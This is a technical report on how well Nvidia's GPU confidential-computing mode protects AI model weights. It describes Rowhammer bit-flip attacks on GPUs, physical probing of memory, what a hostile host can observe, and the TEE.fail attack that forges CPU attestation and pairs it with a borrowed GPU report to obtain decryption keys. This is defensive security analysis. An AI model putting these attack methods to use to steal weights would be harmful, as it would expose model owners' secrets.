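Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks such as this one. The attacker would have to open the package without damaging the processor or the memory stacks, and keep the GPU working afterwards, because the weights stay in memory only while the GPU has power. Restarting the GPU wouldn't help the attacker, since the firmware wipes the memory before it opens the PCIe connection.

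DRAM, the memory used in both HBM and GDDR, holds its contents briefly after the power goes off, and longer when it is cold. Attackers have used this against ordinary computers by chilling the memory modules and moving them to another machine. An HBM stack has no socket, so an attacker would have to detach it from the package before the data faded.

Probing a running GPU means making contact with many tiny wires and recording what crosses them at terabytes per second. Gu and colleagues point to the dense wiring and protective layers of modern packages as obstacles. But an attacker could make the first attempts on GPUs that hold no secrets, so destroying several would cost only money. A successful tap would not have to last long, because at 3 terabytes per second an H100 reads its entire 80 gigabytes of memory in under 30 milliseconds, and it reads the same weights again for the next token.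 Someone who could tap only part of the wiring could still collect part of the model.

A dishonest technician is very unlikely to manage this. A state laboratory with the server in its own building might, but nobody outside such laboratories can reliably estimate how long it would take.

### Flipping bits with Rowhammer

Rowhammer attacks use only software to flip bits in memory. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, arranged in rows. Activating one row many times in quick succession makes charge leak from the rows next to it, until some of their bits flip. The flips do not themselves reveal data to the attacker, but a flipped bit in a page table, which records the memory a program may use, can give the attacker's program access to another program's memory.

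*GPUHammer* (2025) first showed this on an Nvidia GPU, with eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card from the Ampere generation. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more. Memory chips refresh the neighbours of rows that seem unusually busy. Earlier attacks misdirected this defence by accessing decoy rows as often as the real targets, which wasted most of their accesses. Lin and colleagues found that the defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, so they could access the targets heavily for five intervals and fill the sixth with decoys.

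| GPU | Memory | Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | GPUHammer | 16 |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | GPUThor | 114,488 |
| RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | GPUThor | 377,552 |
| RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | GPUThor | 75,024 |
| RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | GPUThor | 72,768 |
| A100 | HBM2e | GPUHammer | none |

The headline increase of 23,500 times compares a result on an A5000 with the earlier result on an A6000. On the same A6000, the increase is about 7,200 times, which is still large enough to raise the practical danger.

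Nvidia had recommended error-correcting code (ECC) as the main defence. ECC stores extra bits with each block of data so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit and detect two. With ECC on, the A6000 still had about one uncorrectable error per hour. Lin and colleagues spent four days searching for flips in useful places, then gained read and write access to any GPU memory in less than two minutes. From there they became administrator of the host computer. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, reported in August that Nvidia had published guidance on the attack.

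None of these attacks has worked on HBM. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the HBM GPUs they tested, nor on newer GDDR6 cards. However, *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) reports Rowhammer flips in laboratory tests of six HBM2 chips, so HBM is not immune. The error rate and the number of activations needed for a first flip varied from chip to chip. The chips were on boards with programmable processors, which give a tester closer control of the memory than a GPU program has. The attacks on GPUs may have failed because the GPU's defences work, or because nobody has found the right access pattern yet. Newer memory such as HBM3 has its own error correction inside the chip, but Lin and colleagues expect several flips at once to defeat this correction too.

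### Rowhammer against a GPU in CC mode

CC mode limits who could try such an attack. Lin and colleagues assume the attacker can run programs on the GPU. In CC mode the GPU belongs to a single CVM, so neither the host's administrator nor another customer can run programs on it.

The administrator can still reach the small unprotected part of GPU memory over PCIe, and might try to disturb rows at the edge of the protected region. None of these studies tested this attack, and PCIe accesses may be too slow for it to work.

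A program inside the CVM, such as code that a customer submits to a shared model service, is a more plausible attacker. If somebody finds a pattern that works on HBM, such a program could corrupt the GPU's page tables and read another process's weights. The model's owner can avoid this risk by keeping other people's code out of the CVM that holds the weights.

The last step of the published attack, from GPU memory to the host, should fail in CC mode. Lin and colleagues altered a page-table entry to make the GPU access CPU memory. With bounce buffers, the CPU blocks the GPU from the CVM's private memory, and a compute engine that has accessed the protected region faults if it tries to reach memory outside that region. TEE-I/O would weaken this protection because the CPU would accept the GPU's requests for private memory, so a successful attack inside the GPU could spread to the rest of the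 CVM.

Memory encryption may also make Rowhammer less effective on the RTX PRO 6000. With some encryption methods, one flipped bit in the ciphertext turns a whole 16-byte block into random data after decryption. The page-table entries that Lin and colleagues attacked are 16 bytes long, so the attacker could no longer choose where the corrupted entry points. Nvidia does not name the method in its release notes, and with other methods only the corresponding bit of the decrypted data would flip.

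### What encrypting HBM would need

On Hopper and on the B200 and B300, anyone who can open a working package and probe its wiring can read the weights, and no update is likely to change that. The GPU would have to encrypt every write to memory and decrypt every read, at terabytes per second. Only dedicated circuits can do this, so owners of these GPUs would need new chips. The RTX PRO 6000 shows that Nvidia can already build such circuits. The B200 could conceivably contain disabled ones that firmware could switch on, but nothing Nvidia has published suggests this.

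Nvidia has not said how much encryption slows the RTX PRO 6000. Chrapek and colleagues expect HBM encryption to add noticeable overhead, because memory encryption was a major source of overhead in their CPU tests. In those tests, Intel's TDX slowed a Llama 2 model by 5.5 to 10.7 per cent on a single processor, although part of the slowdown came from running in a virtual machine. Encryption may slow a GPU less, because a GPU keeps many reads in progress at once, so a short delay on each one matters less.

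Checking for tampering would use more memory and bandwidth than encryption alone, because the GPU would have to store and fetch a tag with the data. As a rough comparison, ECC on GDDR6 cards takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory and slows some programs by up to 10 per cent.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, may or may not encrypt its HBM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", but Hopper's firewall already protects memory without encrypting it.

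## Weaknesses found after release, and who could repair them

After Hopper went on sale, Nvidia and outside researchers found weaknesses in confidential servers. The GPU weaknesses are mostly minor, and Nvidia can repair them with new drivers and firmware. The serious weakness is in the CPU, and an attack called TEE.fail exploits it. The attack lets someone with physical access to a server forge the evidence that releases a model's decryption key, and no update can remove the weakness from CPUs already in use.

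### What a hostile host can still observe

In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues gave the first detailed outside account of the H100's CC mode. They reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team and presented a revised version of the paper, *Blueprint*, at the machine learning conference MLSys in 2026.

The team instrumented Nvidia's open-source kernel driver, replaced the OpenSSL encryption library with their own copy that logged each call, and read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile administrator could. They sorted the traffic between CPU and GPU into six paths.

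| Path | What it carries | What the host can still observe |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Requests to set up and manage the GPU | Queue headers, including the pointers to the next command |
| Copies by the GPU System Processor | The driver's own data | How long each copy takes |
| Memory faults | Error reports from the GPU | A pointer that moves when the GPU logs a new fault |
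| Unified virtual memory | Page moves and page-table updates | The queue and completion signals of one set-up channel |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed memory | The orders and their completion signals |
| CUDA programs | Weights, prompts and kernels | Unknown, because this part of Nvidia's software is closed |

Commands to the GPU System Processor leak the most information. The driver encrypts each command's content but leaves its header in plaintext, and the header's length field can be enough to identify the type of command. Gu and colleagues say a hostile host could also change the queue's pointers so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands, but they report no test of this. If this channel counts its messages as the copy engines do, a repeated or reordered command would fail its check. The attack would then be more likely to stop the GPU from working, which an administrator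 can do more easily by cutting the power.

The team also timed 4,394 copies by the GPU System Processor over the life of one CVM. Copies of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but 4,096-byte copies took noticeably longer, so an observer could estimate how much data moved. The timing reveals little about a model, because its weights travel through the copy engines instead.

For unified virtual memory, the driver uses one channel to SEC2, the GPU's security controller, to set up 16 pairs of protected channels that launch work. Commands on the set-up channel are signed, but its queue is unprotected in shared memory. An attacker could point the queue at other commands, but SEC2 should reject them because their signatures would not match.

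Scrubbing commands also carry signatures, and the host can read them. SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but can't encrypt it, so its completion signals cross shared memory in plaintext. An attacker who forged one might make the driver reuse memory before SEC2 has erased it. The old data would still be in the protected region, where the host can't reach it, so the main danger would be to programs that share a CVM.

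The researchers could observe the least about the path that matters most to an owner of model weights. They saw Nvidia's CUDA software collect keys for the copy engines and for SEC2, but did not see how it protects the small structures that launch each kernel, so their description of that protection is a reasoned guess.

In the scan, the firewall cut the number of readable non-zero values in the control registers from about 333,000 to 1,042, a reduction of 99.7 per cent. This is a better measure than the share of registers that returned zero, 99.78 per cent, which overstates the firewall's effect because most of those addresses returned only error codes with CC mode off.

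The findings let a host roughly track what the GPU is doing and perhaps disturb it, but none of them exposes weights, prompts or session keys.

### What Nvidia changed

Gu and colleagues report a single change, which affects the keys for scrubbing commands. Earlier drivers signed these commands with a key also used for SEC2's other kernel work. Newer drivers give scrubbing two keys of its own, which are among the 44 that an H100 session now uses. One signs the commands, and the other is meant for encryption but is not yet used. The researchers suggest that Nvidia may later encrypt the commands with it. They do not say whether Nvidia made the change because of their report.

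They recommended further repairs, such as encrypting the queue headers and making each command's timing independent of its content. The 2026 version still describes those exposures as present.

Nvidia's driver and firmware teams would have to make nearly all of these repairs. Because the GPU System Processor's firmware ships with the driver, whoever prepares the CVM can install a repair to either without waiting for the server's operator. The completion signals are harder to fix if SEC2's circuits cannot encrypt at all, but the copy engines already encrypt the matching signals for unified virtual memory, so Nvidia could perhaps send these the same way.

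Blackwell could avoid most of these leaks with TEE-I/O, which would let the queues stay in the CVM's private memory and encrypt everything on the link. An observer could still time the traffic. With bounce buffers, Nvidia's programmers have to decide whether each small structure needs protection, and Gu and colleagues point out that they can miss some.

### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU report

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik, showed that a tap on a server's main memory can defeat the attestation of Intel's TEEs. The team recorded the encrypted traffic between the CPU and its DDR5 memory, the type in current servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. According to SecurityWeek, two similar attacks from the preceding weeks, WireTap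 and Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4 memory.

The attack works because Intel's and AMD's server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer cannot read the data but can see when a value comes back. If a program handles a secret key in a way that makes some values recur, the pattern of repeats can reveal the key. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted deterministic encryption on servers to protect up to a terabyte.

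The researchers used this to extract the key that underlies an Intel server's attestation reports. The server was up to date, and its attestation status was fully trusted. With the key, they could sign a report for a CVM that did not exist.

An attacker can pass the GPU's side of the check without attacking the GPU. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, explains that Nvidia's report does not identify the CVM that the GPU serves. The attacker can therefore collect a valid report from any genuine GPU in CC mode and submit it alongside the forged CPU report. Chuang and colleagues did this with a GPU in a different computer. Their programming notebook and chat interface for a language model passed both checks while running with no protection. Both applications relied on dstack, a deployment toolkit from the hosting company Phala.

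The attack defeats the check that owners of weights rely on before their decryption key is released. The key broker receives a CPU report and a GPU report that both pass verification, and sends the key to a machine whose administrator can read everything. The thief doesn't have to open a GPU package or decode NVLink. Unless the broker accepts only particular machines, the thief can forge the CPU report with a key from any affected Intel CPU, not just the one in the server the owner meant to use.

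The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. This is only weak reassurance, because an attacker who stole weights this way would leave the owner with a normal-looking attestation record.

### How the chip makers responded

Intel and AMD published their responses on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and states that AMD plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel told them that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in current CPUs.

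AMD's latest processors include a feature that hides a CVM's ciphertext from the hypervisor. It protects against software attacks but not against a tap on the memory wiring, and the researchers extracted signing keys from inside a CVM on a Zen 5 EPYC processor that had the feature.

Nvidia does not seem to have published an advisory of its own. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against probes on main memory among the goals of CC mode, but Nvidia relies on the CPU makers for it, and they exclude the attack from their threat models. Nvidia's notes for Confidential Containers name two Intel processor families, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. Both belong to generations that Intel lists as affected, so a buyer who follows Nvidia's recommendations and chooses Intel gets a vulnerable CPU.

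### Would binding the GPU to its virtual machine help?

Nvidia could try to make the GPU's report identify the CVM. The GPU's firmware might add a fingerprint of its session with the CVM to the signed report, so that a report from another machine would not match. This would probably need only new firmware and verification software, on Hopper as well as Blackwell. Intel (2026) already offers a service that checks a CVM and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure, but this prevents borrowing only if it also proves that the CVM and GPUs are connected.

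Binding would stop an attacker who has no confidential GPU, such as a dishonest hosting company that charges for protected GPUs and uses ordinary ones. It would not stop a customer who hosts the model on a genuine Hopper or Blackwell server. That customer could connect the GPU to a fake CVM, and the GPU's report would correctly name the fake CVM as the one it is connected to. The GPU cannot detect the fake by itself, because the proof that a CVM is real comes from the CPU's signing key, which the attacker has.

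TDISP has the same problem. On Blackwell, a trusted component on the CPU side would bind the GPU to the CVM, and the model's owner would rely on the CPU's evidence of the binding. Someone who can forge that evidence can also forge the binding. Hopper cannot use TDISP. TEE-I/O would therefore leave the main gap open on both generations, even after the Linux and driver work is complete.

If the CPU's memory encryption never produced the same ciphertext twice, the cause would be removed, because a tap would show no repeats to analyse. The GPU would not have to change, so this would protect Hopper and Blackwell equally, but the owner of a Hopper server would need a new CPU and in practice probably a new server. Chuang and colleagues say encrypting so much memory in this way needs further research, and they expect memory taps to remain usable for the foreseeable future.

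Replacing the CPU in one server would not be enough, because a thief could still forge a report with a key from an older CPU. The key broker would also have to refuse every affected CPU model. With current hardware, that policy would exclude nearly every confidential server.

The broker can already adopt a narrower policy by keeping a list of individual CPUs known to be in safe places and refusing all others. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects, which had accepted any machine with a valid attestation, are adopting such lists or checking the machine's location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum, separates the question of who has custody of a machine from that of what software it runs, and attestation alone verifies only the software.

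Large cloud companies can supply part of the missing evidence. Microsoft's Azure checks a TEE's evidence and issues its own token, while Google signs certificates for the virtual security chip in its virtual machines (Rezabek et al., 2026). The model's owner then trusts the cloud company to guard the hardware. In a customer's own building, only the customer could give a similar guarantee. A list of approved CPUs would still block keys stolen from other CPUs, but the customer could attack the approved CPU.

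### When the encryption counter runs out

Nvidia warns in its August 2025 release notes that Protected PCIe applications crash when a copy engine runs out of initialisation vectors. This warning is hard to reconcile with Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper from the same month, which gives the supply of vectors as 2⁹⁶ − 1, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

The two statements are far apart. An H100 moves about 3 gigabytes per second from the CPU. If it did so in pieces of 517 kilobytes, the size that Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200, it would use about 5,900 vectors per second, and 2⁹⁶ vectors would last about 30 million times the age of the universe.

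The likely explanation is that only some of the 96 bits count messages. Gu and colleagues found that channels on the same copy engine share keys but count messages separately. Two such channels would soon produce the same vector unless part of it identified the channel. Nvidia also calls its vectors "deterministic", the standard term for a design in which one field identifies the sender and another counts messages.

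Nvidia doesn't state in either document how it divides the bits. At 5,900 messages per second, a 64-bit counter would last about 100 million years and a 32-bit counter about eight and a half days. Nvidia warns about exhaustion, so the counter is probably much closer to 32 bits. Each message uses one counter value regardless of length, so a program that sends many small messages could reach the limit without moving much data.

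A copy engine that crashes instead of reusing an initialization vector causes some downtime but keeps the weights secret. AES-GCM encrypts a message by combining it with a stream of pseudorandom bits derived from the key and the vector, so repeating a vector under the same key repeats the stream. An eavesdropper can then cancel out the stream by combining the two ciphertexts, and anyone who knows one of the messages can read the other. Reuse can also expose the value that protects the authentication tags, which would let an attacker forge messages.

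Nvidia also gives a separate reason to replace keys, which is that heavy use slowly weakens any AES key. If a key has encrypted n blocks of 16 bytes, an attacker's chance of distinguishing the traffic from random noise is at most about

n² / 2¹²⁹.

Sending an H100 3 gigabytes per second for 30 days under one key would encrypt about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ blocks, which makes the chance of distinguishing the traffic from noise about one in three billion. Recovering weights from the traffic would be much harder. For any realistic server, running out of initialization vectors is therefore the more pressing reason to change keys.

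### Which modes can change keys

Nertney and Mandakolathur write in their white paper that Nvidia's software rotates encryption keys automatically and lets users adjust the timing. According to Nvidia's release notes, however, neither Protected PCIe nor Blackwell's single-GPU mode could rotate keys in August 2025. The white paper's description is therefore correct only for Hopper's single-GPU mode.

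An H100 can rotate keys when used alone, so it should also be able to do so as one of eight, and Protected PCIe probably needs only new software from Nvidia to support rotation. Coordinating rotation across eight GPUs may have delayed that software. For Blackwell, the notes list rotation as "not currently supported", which suggests that Nvidia plans to add it.

Until then, each restart for new keys interrupts the service while the machine repeats attestation and reloads the weights. Under Protected PCIe, all eight GPUs stop together. An operator can schedule the restarts, but Nvidia does not say how many days a given workload can run before its counter is exhausted.

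It is unclear whether later releases solved the problem. Nvidia's notes for Confidential Containers, which cover a newer software stack that supports eight B200s in one CVM, don't list key rotation as either a feature or a limitation. Someone who plans to run a model for weeks without a restart should ask Nvidia.

With TEE-I/O, the PCIe link would have its own keys, and the bounce buffer's counters would matter much less. Replacing those keys safely is not trivial either, since one of the IDE flaws that PCI-SIG disclosed in 2025 may let a receiver accept stale data after a key change.

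### Keeping old firmware out

Fixing a flaw in firmware achieves little if an attacker can reinstall the previous version, which secure boot alone would accept.

According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, rollback to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported" on a Hopper server that runs confidential computing with firmware 1.8.0 or later. Driver release 580 requires at least 1.8.0 on Hopper, so an operator who installs it also loses supported rollback to the older firmware. "Not supported" may only mean that Nvidia does not help anyone who tries to install the old version, so a model's owner should not assume that the board rejects it.

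The restriction prevents operators from going back to an earlier version if a new one turns out to be faulty. Firmware 1.6.0, for example, increased the risk that a GPU or an NVSwitch chip would disappear from the PCIe bus when the server was power-cycled, and operators had to wait for version 1.7.0 to resolve the problem.

Nvidia can also withdraw trust in old firmware without changing anything on the server. It publishes the reference measurements for each driver and firmware version in a signed file, and the verifier checks that file's certificates as well as the GPU's. If Nvidia revokes a file's certificate, a GPU running that version should fail verification even though its firmware is genuine and unaltered.

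The compatibility matrix gives each of these files a status, which can be "CERTHOLD". In ordinary certificate practice, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can later lift or make permanent. A hold would let Nvidia discourage use of a version while operators are still replacing it. An owner of weights should check that the verifier treats a held file as a failure, because a lenient setting would let the old firmware through.

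Revoking firmware takes effect only when somebody verifies the GPU again. A server that passed the check at start-up and never repeats it can keep running the revoked firmware, with the weights already in its memory, until its next restart. This is one reason Nvidia recommends regular attestation. An owner can enforce it by issuing short-lived decryption keys and requiring a new attestation report for each.

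## Models that span more than one server

On the eight-GPU servers that Nvidia supports, a CVM can hold at most eight GPUs. A model that fits in their memory can run inside the protected boundary. A larger model has to spread over several CVMs, and data passing between them takes a slow route through the CPUs. To avoid this, Nvidia began offering a protected boundary that covers a rack of 72 GPUs in late 2026, but nobody outside the company seems to have published a measurement of it.

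### What eight GPUs can hold

A billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 1 gigabyte at 8 bits and half a gigabyte at 4 bits. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141. Asad and Grunseid found 183 gigabytes usable on each B200, and Supermicro's *Secure AI* gives 288 for the B300. The table shows the largest model whose weights alone would fill each system.

| GPUs in one CVM | Memory | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
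|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 80 GB | 40 billion | 80 billion | 160 billion |
| 8 H100 | 640 GB | 320 billion | 640 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| 8 H200 | 1,128 GB | 564 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| 8 B200 | 1,464 GB | 732 billion | 1.5 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | 1.2 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 trillion |

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Eight B200s can hold them with 464 gigabytes to spare, enough for the key-value caches of about 90 conversations at 5 gigabytes each. At 16 bits the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, 536 more than eight B200s have, though eight B300s could hold them. Eight H100s can hold the model only at 4 bits.

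CC mode uses little of this memory. The driver reserves 700 megabytes on each B200 when it starts, or 5.6 gigabytes across eight, and the amount does not grow with the workload.

For serving, the eight-GPU limit mainly affects owners of models well above a trillion parameters, or owners who insist on 16-bit precision. Under Confidential Containers, Nvidia also requires a multi-GPU CVM to take every GPU in the server, so a customer whose model needs two B200s has to take eight.

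Training fills a server's memory at much smaller model sizes. A common method stores each weight and its gradient at 16 bits, plus a 32-bit copy of the weight and two 32-bit running averages used to update it. That takes 16 bytes per parameter, so eight B200s could train a model of about 90 billion parameters and eight B300s one of about 140 billion, not counting the memory needed for activations. Larger models need more servers, unless the owner fine-tunes only a small set of added weights.

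### The detour between servers

Servers in a training cluster normally exchange data through GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. CC mode blocks this access because the GPU's firewall treats the network card like any other device outside the trusted boundary.

The data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and from there to the other GPU. A copy engine first encrypts it into a bounce buffer, and a CPU core in the CVM decrypts it. Because the operator also controls the network, the CVM should then encrypt the data again under a key that it shares with the receiving CVM. The receiver performs these steps in reverse. Each byte is therefore encrypted or decrypted six times, four of them on CPU cores. The CVMs cannot forward the first ciphertext, because each GPU has its own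 session keys.

Asad and Grunseid's single-server figures give a rough idea of the speed between servers, which they did not measure. Data left a B200 at 10.7 gigabytes per second and entered it at 10.2. A network card rated at 400 gigabits per second, a common choice for such servers, can carry 50 gigabytes per second, so data taking the detour would use about a fifth of that capacity. Programs written for RDMA also expect pinned memory, which Asad and Grunseid say their CVM did not support, so engineers may have to adapt the software before it works.

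How much this slows training depends on how often the servers exchange gradients. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, and each step took 15.8 seconds in CC mode. The model's 16-bit gradients total 82 gigabytes, or about 10 per GPU. If many such servers trained copies of the model together using a ring all-reduce, each GPU would send about 20 gigabytes per step, nearly twice its share of the gradients. That would take 0.4 seconds with direct access at 50 gigabytes per second, but 2 seconds with the detour, or 4 if sending and receiving have to share the GPU's one encrypting core. The detour would therefore lengthen the step by 13 to 25 per cent, on top of the overhead inside each server. Programs could hide part of this delay by sending gradients while the GPUs compute.

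Spreading a mixture-of-experts model's experts across servers would probably slow it down more, because tokens have to cross the network at every layer that uses experts. Pipeline parallelism should slow it down least. If each layer passes on 8,192 16-bit numbers per token, an 8,000-token prompt produces 131 megabytes of activations, which take about 13 milliseconds to leave one GPU and 13 more to enter the next. An owner could plausibly serve a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits this way on two B200 servers, with half the layers on each. Each CVM would have to verify the other before sending it anything.

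The detour also slows services that process prompts and generate answers on separate servers. Large services often split the work this way because prompt processing, or prefill, keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while generation is limited mostly by memory speed, so each server can be tuned for its job. The first server must send the key-value cache to the second before the second can write the rest of the answer. Sending a 5-gigabyte cache from one GPU would take 0.1 seconds over a direct connection running at 50 gigabytes per second. By the detour, the cache would take about half a second to leave the first GPU and another half second to enter the second, although the two transfers can overlap.

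A cache spread evenly over eight GPUs would move about eight times as fast as one held on a single GPU, because each GPU has its own encrypted session. Splitting the two stages between servers is therefore least attractive where every GPU serves its own copy of a small model. Asad and Grunseid call the split a harder integration problem in CC mode but don't say how large the slowdown is. An operator can avoid the problem by running both stages on the same server.

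TEE-I/O would remove the detour, but only if the network card supports it as well as the GPU and CPU.

### Grace Blackwell racks

Nvidia also sells Blackwell GPUs in racks. The GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs over NVLink and pairs them with 36 of Nvidia's Arm-based Grace CPUs. Nvidia lists 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory for the rack, enough for more than six copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. The GB300 NVL72 is the newer version. A model can spread across the whole rack without using a network card, which would avoid the detour for all but the largest jobs.

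For most of 2026, Nvidia's published support for CC mode did not include these racks. Its notes for Confidential Containers listed the GPUs only with Intel and AMD processors, and a later version added the eight-GPU B300 server but no rack. In its 2026 post on Blackwell, Nvidia said multi-GPU protection covered "up to 8" GPUs.

The Grace CPU is the main reason. CC mode was built around a CVM, and Grace cannot create one because it lacks Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), the counterpart to TDX and SEV-SNP. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Nvidia fixed Grace's design before Arm had finished the standard, and judged that releasing the chip was more urgent than waiting. CCA relies on hardware features, so new firmware is very unlikely to add it.

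Other evidence seemed to suggest the opposite. In another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user learned that Nvidia's small desktop machine with an Arm CPU and a Blackwell GPU does not support confidential computing. The user asked whether the same was true of the GB200 and was told that the restriction was specific to the desktop chip. The server maker Supermicro also advertised confidential computing for the GB300 NVL72.

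An October 2026 announcement largely explains the conflict. 界面新闻 (Jiemian News) reported in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) that Nvidia had launched a mode called Confidential Bare Metal and extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks. Google Cloud was to offer the protection on its A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 version.

On bare metal, a customer gets a whole physical machine without the provider's hypervisor. In Nvidia's new mode, the model company runs and verifies the machine itself, and Nvidia says the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. Grace cannot run a CVM, so the racks probably gained support through this mode. If so, Nvidia worked around the missing CPU feature with software and a different division of trust, and owners of existing racks may not need new hardware.

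Without a CVM, the workaround needs another way to protect the CPU's memory. On a bare-metal Grace machine, the owner of the weights presumably relies on attestation that the machine started the model company's software and nothing else. That would keep the provider's administrators out, but it would not by itself hide the CPU's memory from a probe. Jiemian News mentions hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access control, but doesn't explain what each protects on Grace. Before sending weights to such a rack, an owner should ask whether Grace encrypts its main memory and its link to the GPUs. If it does not, someone with a tap on the wiring might read the weights as they load, without having to forge an attestation report as in the TEE.fail attack.

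### What Nvidia claims for Vera Rubin

Nvidia designed its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, to protect the whole system. It has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the successors to Blackwell and Grace. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that Nvidia presented rack-scale confidential computing as one of the rack's features in January 2026. Nvidia promised availability in the second half of the year.

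According to Nvidia, the GPUs, the CPUs and the links between them form a single security domain that isolates models, training data and prompts. If this works as described, the memory available inside one protected boundary grows from about two terabytes on eight B300s to that of a whole rack, and the CPU no longer forces a choice between bare metal and no protection.

Joining a rack into one domain is harder than joining eight GPUs on a board. An NVL72 consists of 18 separate computers with four GPUs each, so shared keys and trust have to be established between GPUs controlled by different operating systems. The verifier has to check 108 CPUs and GPUs, as well as the NVSwitch chips. One GPU with revoked firmware should make a strict verifier reject the whole rack, so the operator has to update all the parts together. A talk on the programme of CC Summit (2026), an industry conference held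 in June, covered Nvidia's solution for several machines and presented attesting so many devices as one system as an open challenge.

Cloud companies began offering the racks in the autumn. CoreWeave made them available on 1 October (Patrizio, 2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*). Google's version was due in Europe in November, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026, *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*). Amazon followed on 1 December (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*).

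These dates are for renting the racks, and a customer still has to confirm with each provider that CC mode works on them. Jiemian News's report on the October announcement listed eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 CPUs among the newly supported systems but did not mention the Vera Rubin rack. Nvidia may already have counted the rack as supported, or may have planned to add it later.

Nvidia describes the rack's speed in CC mode as "near-unencrypted" but gives no overhead figure with the phrase. No independent team appears to have tested the claim by early December 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reported November results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in which the rack trained up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the generation in the GB300. Those results compare two generations of hardware, so they don't measure the overhead of CC mode, which would require testing the same rack with the mode on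 and off.

A test of the full rack should measure kernel launch times and the bandwidth of an all-reduce across all 72 GPUs with encryption on. On Blackwell, kernel launches in CC mode took about twice as long with eight GPUs in the CVM as with one, and Asad and Grunseid concluded that the delay grows with the size of the group. If it kept growing up to 72 GPUs, programs with many short kernels would run much more slowly. It may not, because each of the rack's computers launches work only on its own four GPUs. Encryption reduced all-reduce bandwidth by 16 per cent on four B200s.

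The largest clusters span many racks. Nvidia is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a system with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, the equivalent of about 380 racks. Traffic between racks goes through network cards. Nvidia describes the security domain as covering the GPUs, the CPUs and "interconnects", which leaves unclear whether the rack's ConnectX-9 network cards can read protected GPU memory directly. If they can't, a training run that needs more than one rack will have to send data between racks through the CPUs, as a Blackwell server does when a run needs more than eight GPUs.

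## How long each fix took, and what holders of model weights can do meanwhile

In July 2023, Nvidia acknowledged in its first white paper on Hopper's CC mode that encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced throughput. The first dated report of eight B200s running in production with encrypted links came 31 months later. For more than a third of that time, Nvidia was already shipping the B200 and customers were waiting for software. H100 servers cannot get this fix, so their owners remain exposed until they replace the servers or move the weights elsewhere.

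### The dates

The table shows when each limitation became public and when a remedy reached customers.

| Limitation | First public notice | New silicon announced | Silicon shipped | Driver support | Customers could rent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU per CVM on Hopper | Feb 2024 | Not needed | Not needed | Apr 2025 | Unclear |
| Slow or plaintext links between Hopper GPUs | Jul 2023 | Mar 2024 | About Jan 2025 | Between Nov 2025 and Mar 2026 | Mar 2026 |
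| No direct GPU access to CVM memory | Feb 2024 | Mar 2024 | About Jan 2025 | Not by mid-2026 | Not by mid-2026 |
| No key rotation on single Hopper GPUs | Feb 2024 | Not needed | Not needed | By Aug 2025 | Unclear |
| No CC mode on Grace Blackwell racks | Mar 2024 (launch) | Not needed | Not needed | Oct 2026 | Announced Oct 2026 |
| Plaintext weights in HBM | 2023 | None | None | None | None |
| Forgeable CPU attestation (TEE.fail) | Oct 2025 | None | None | None | None |

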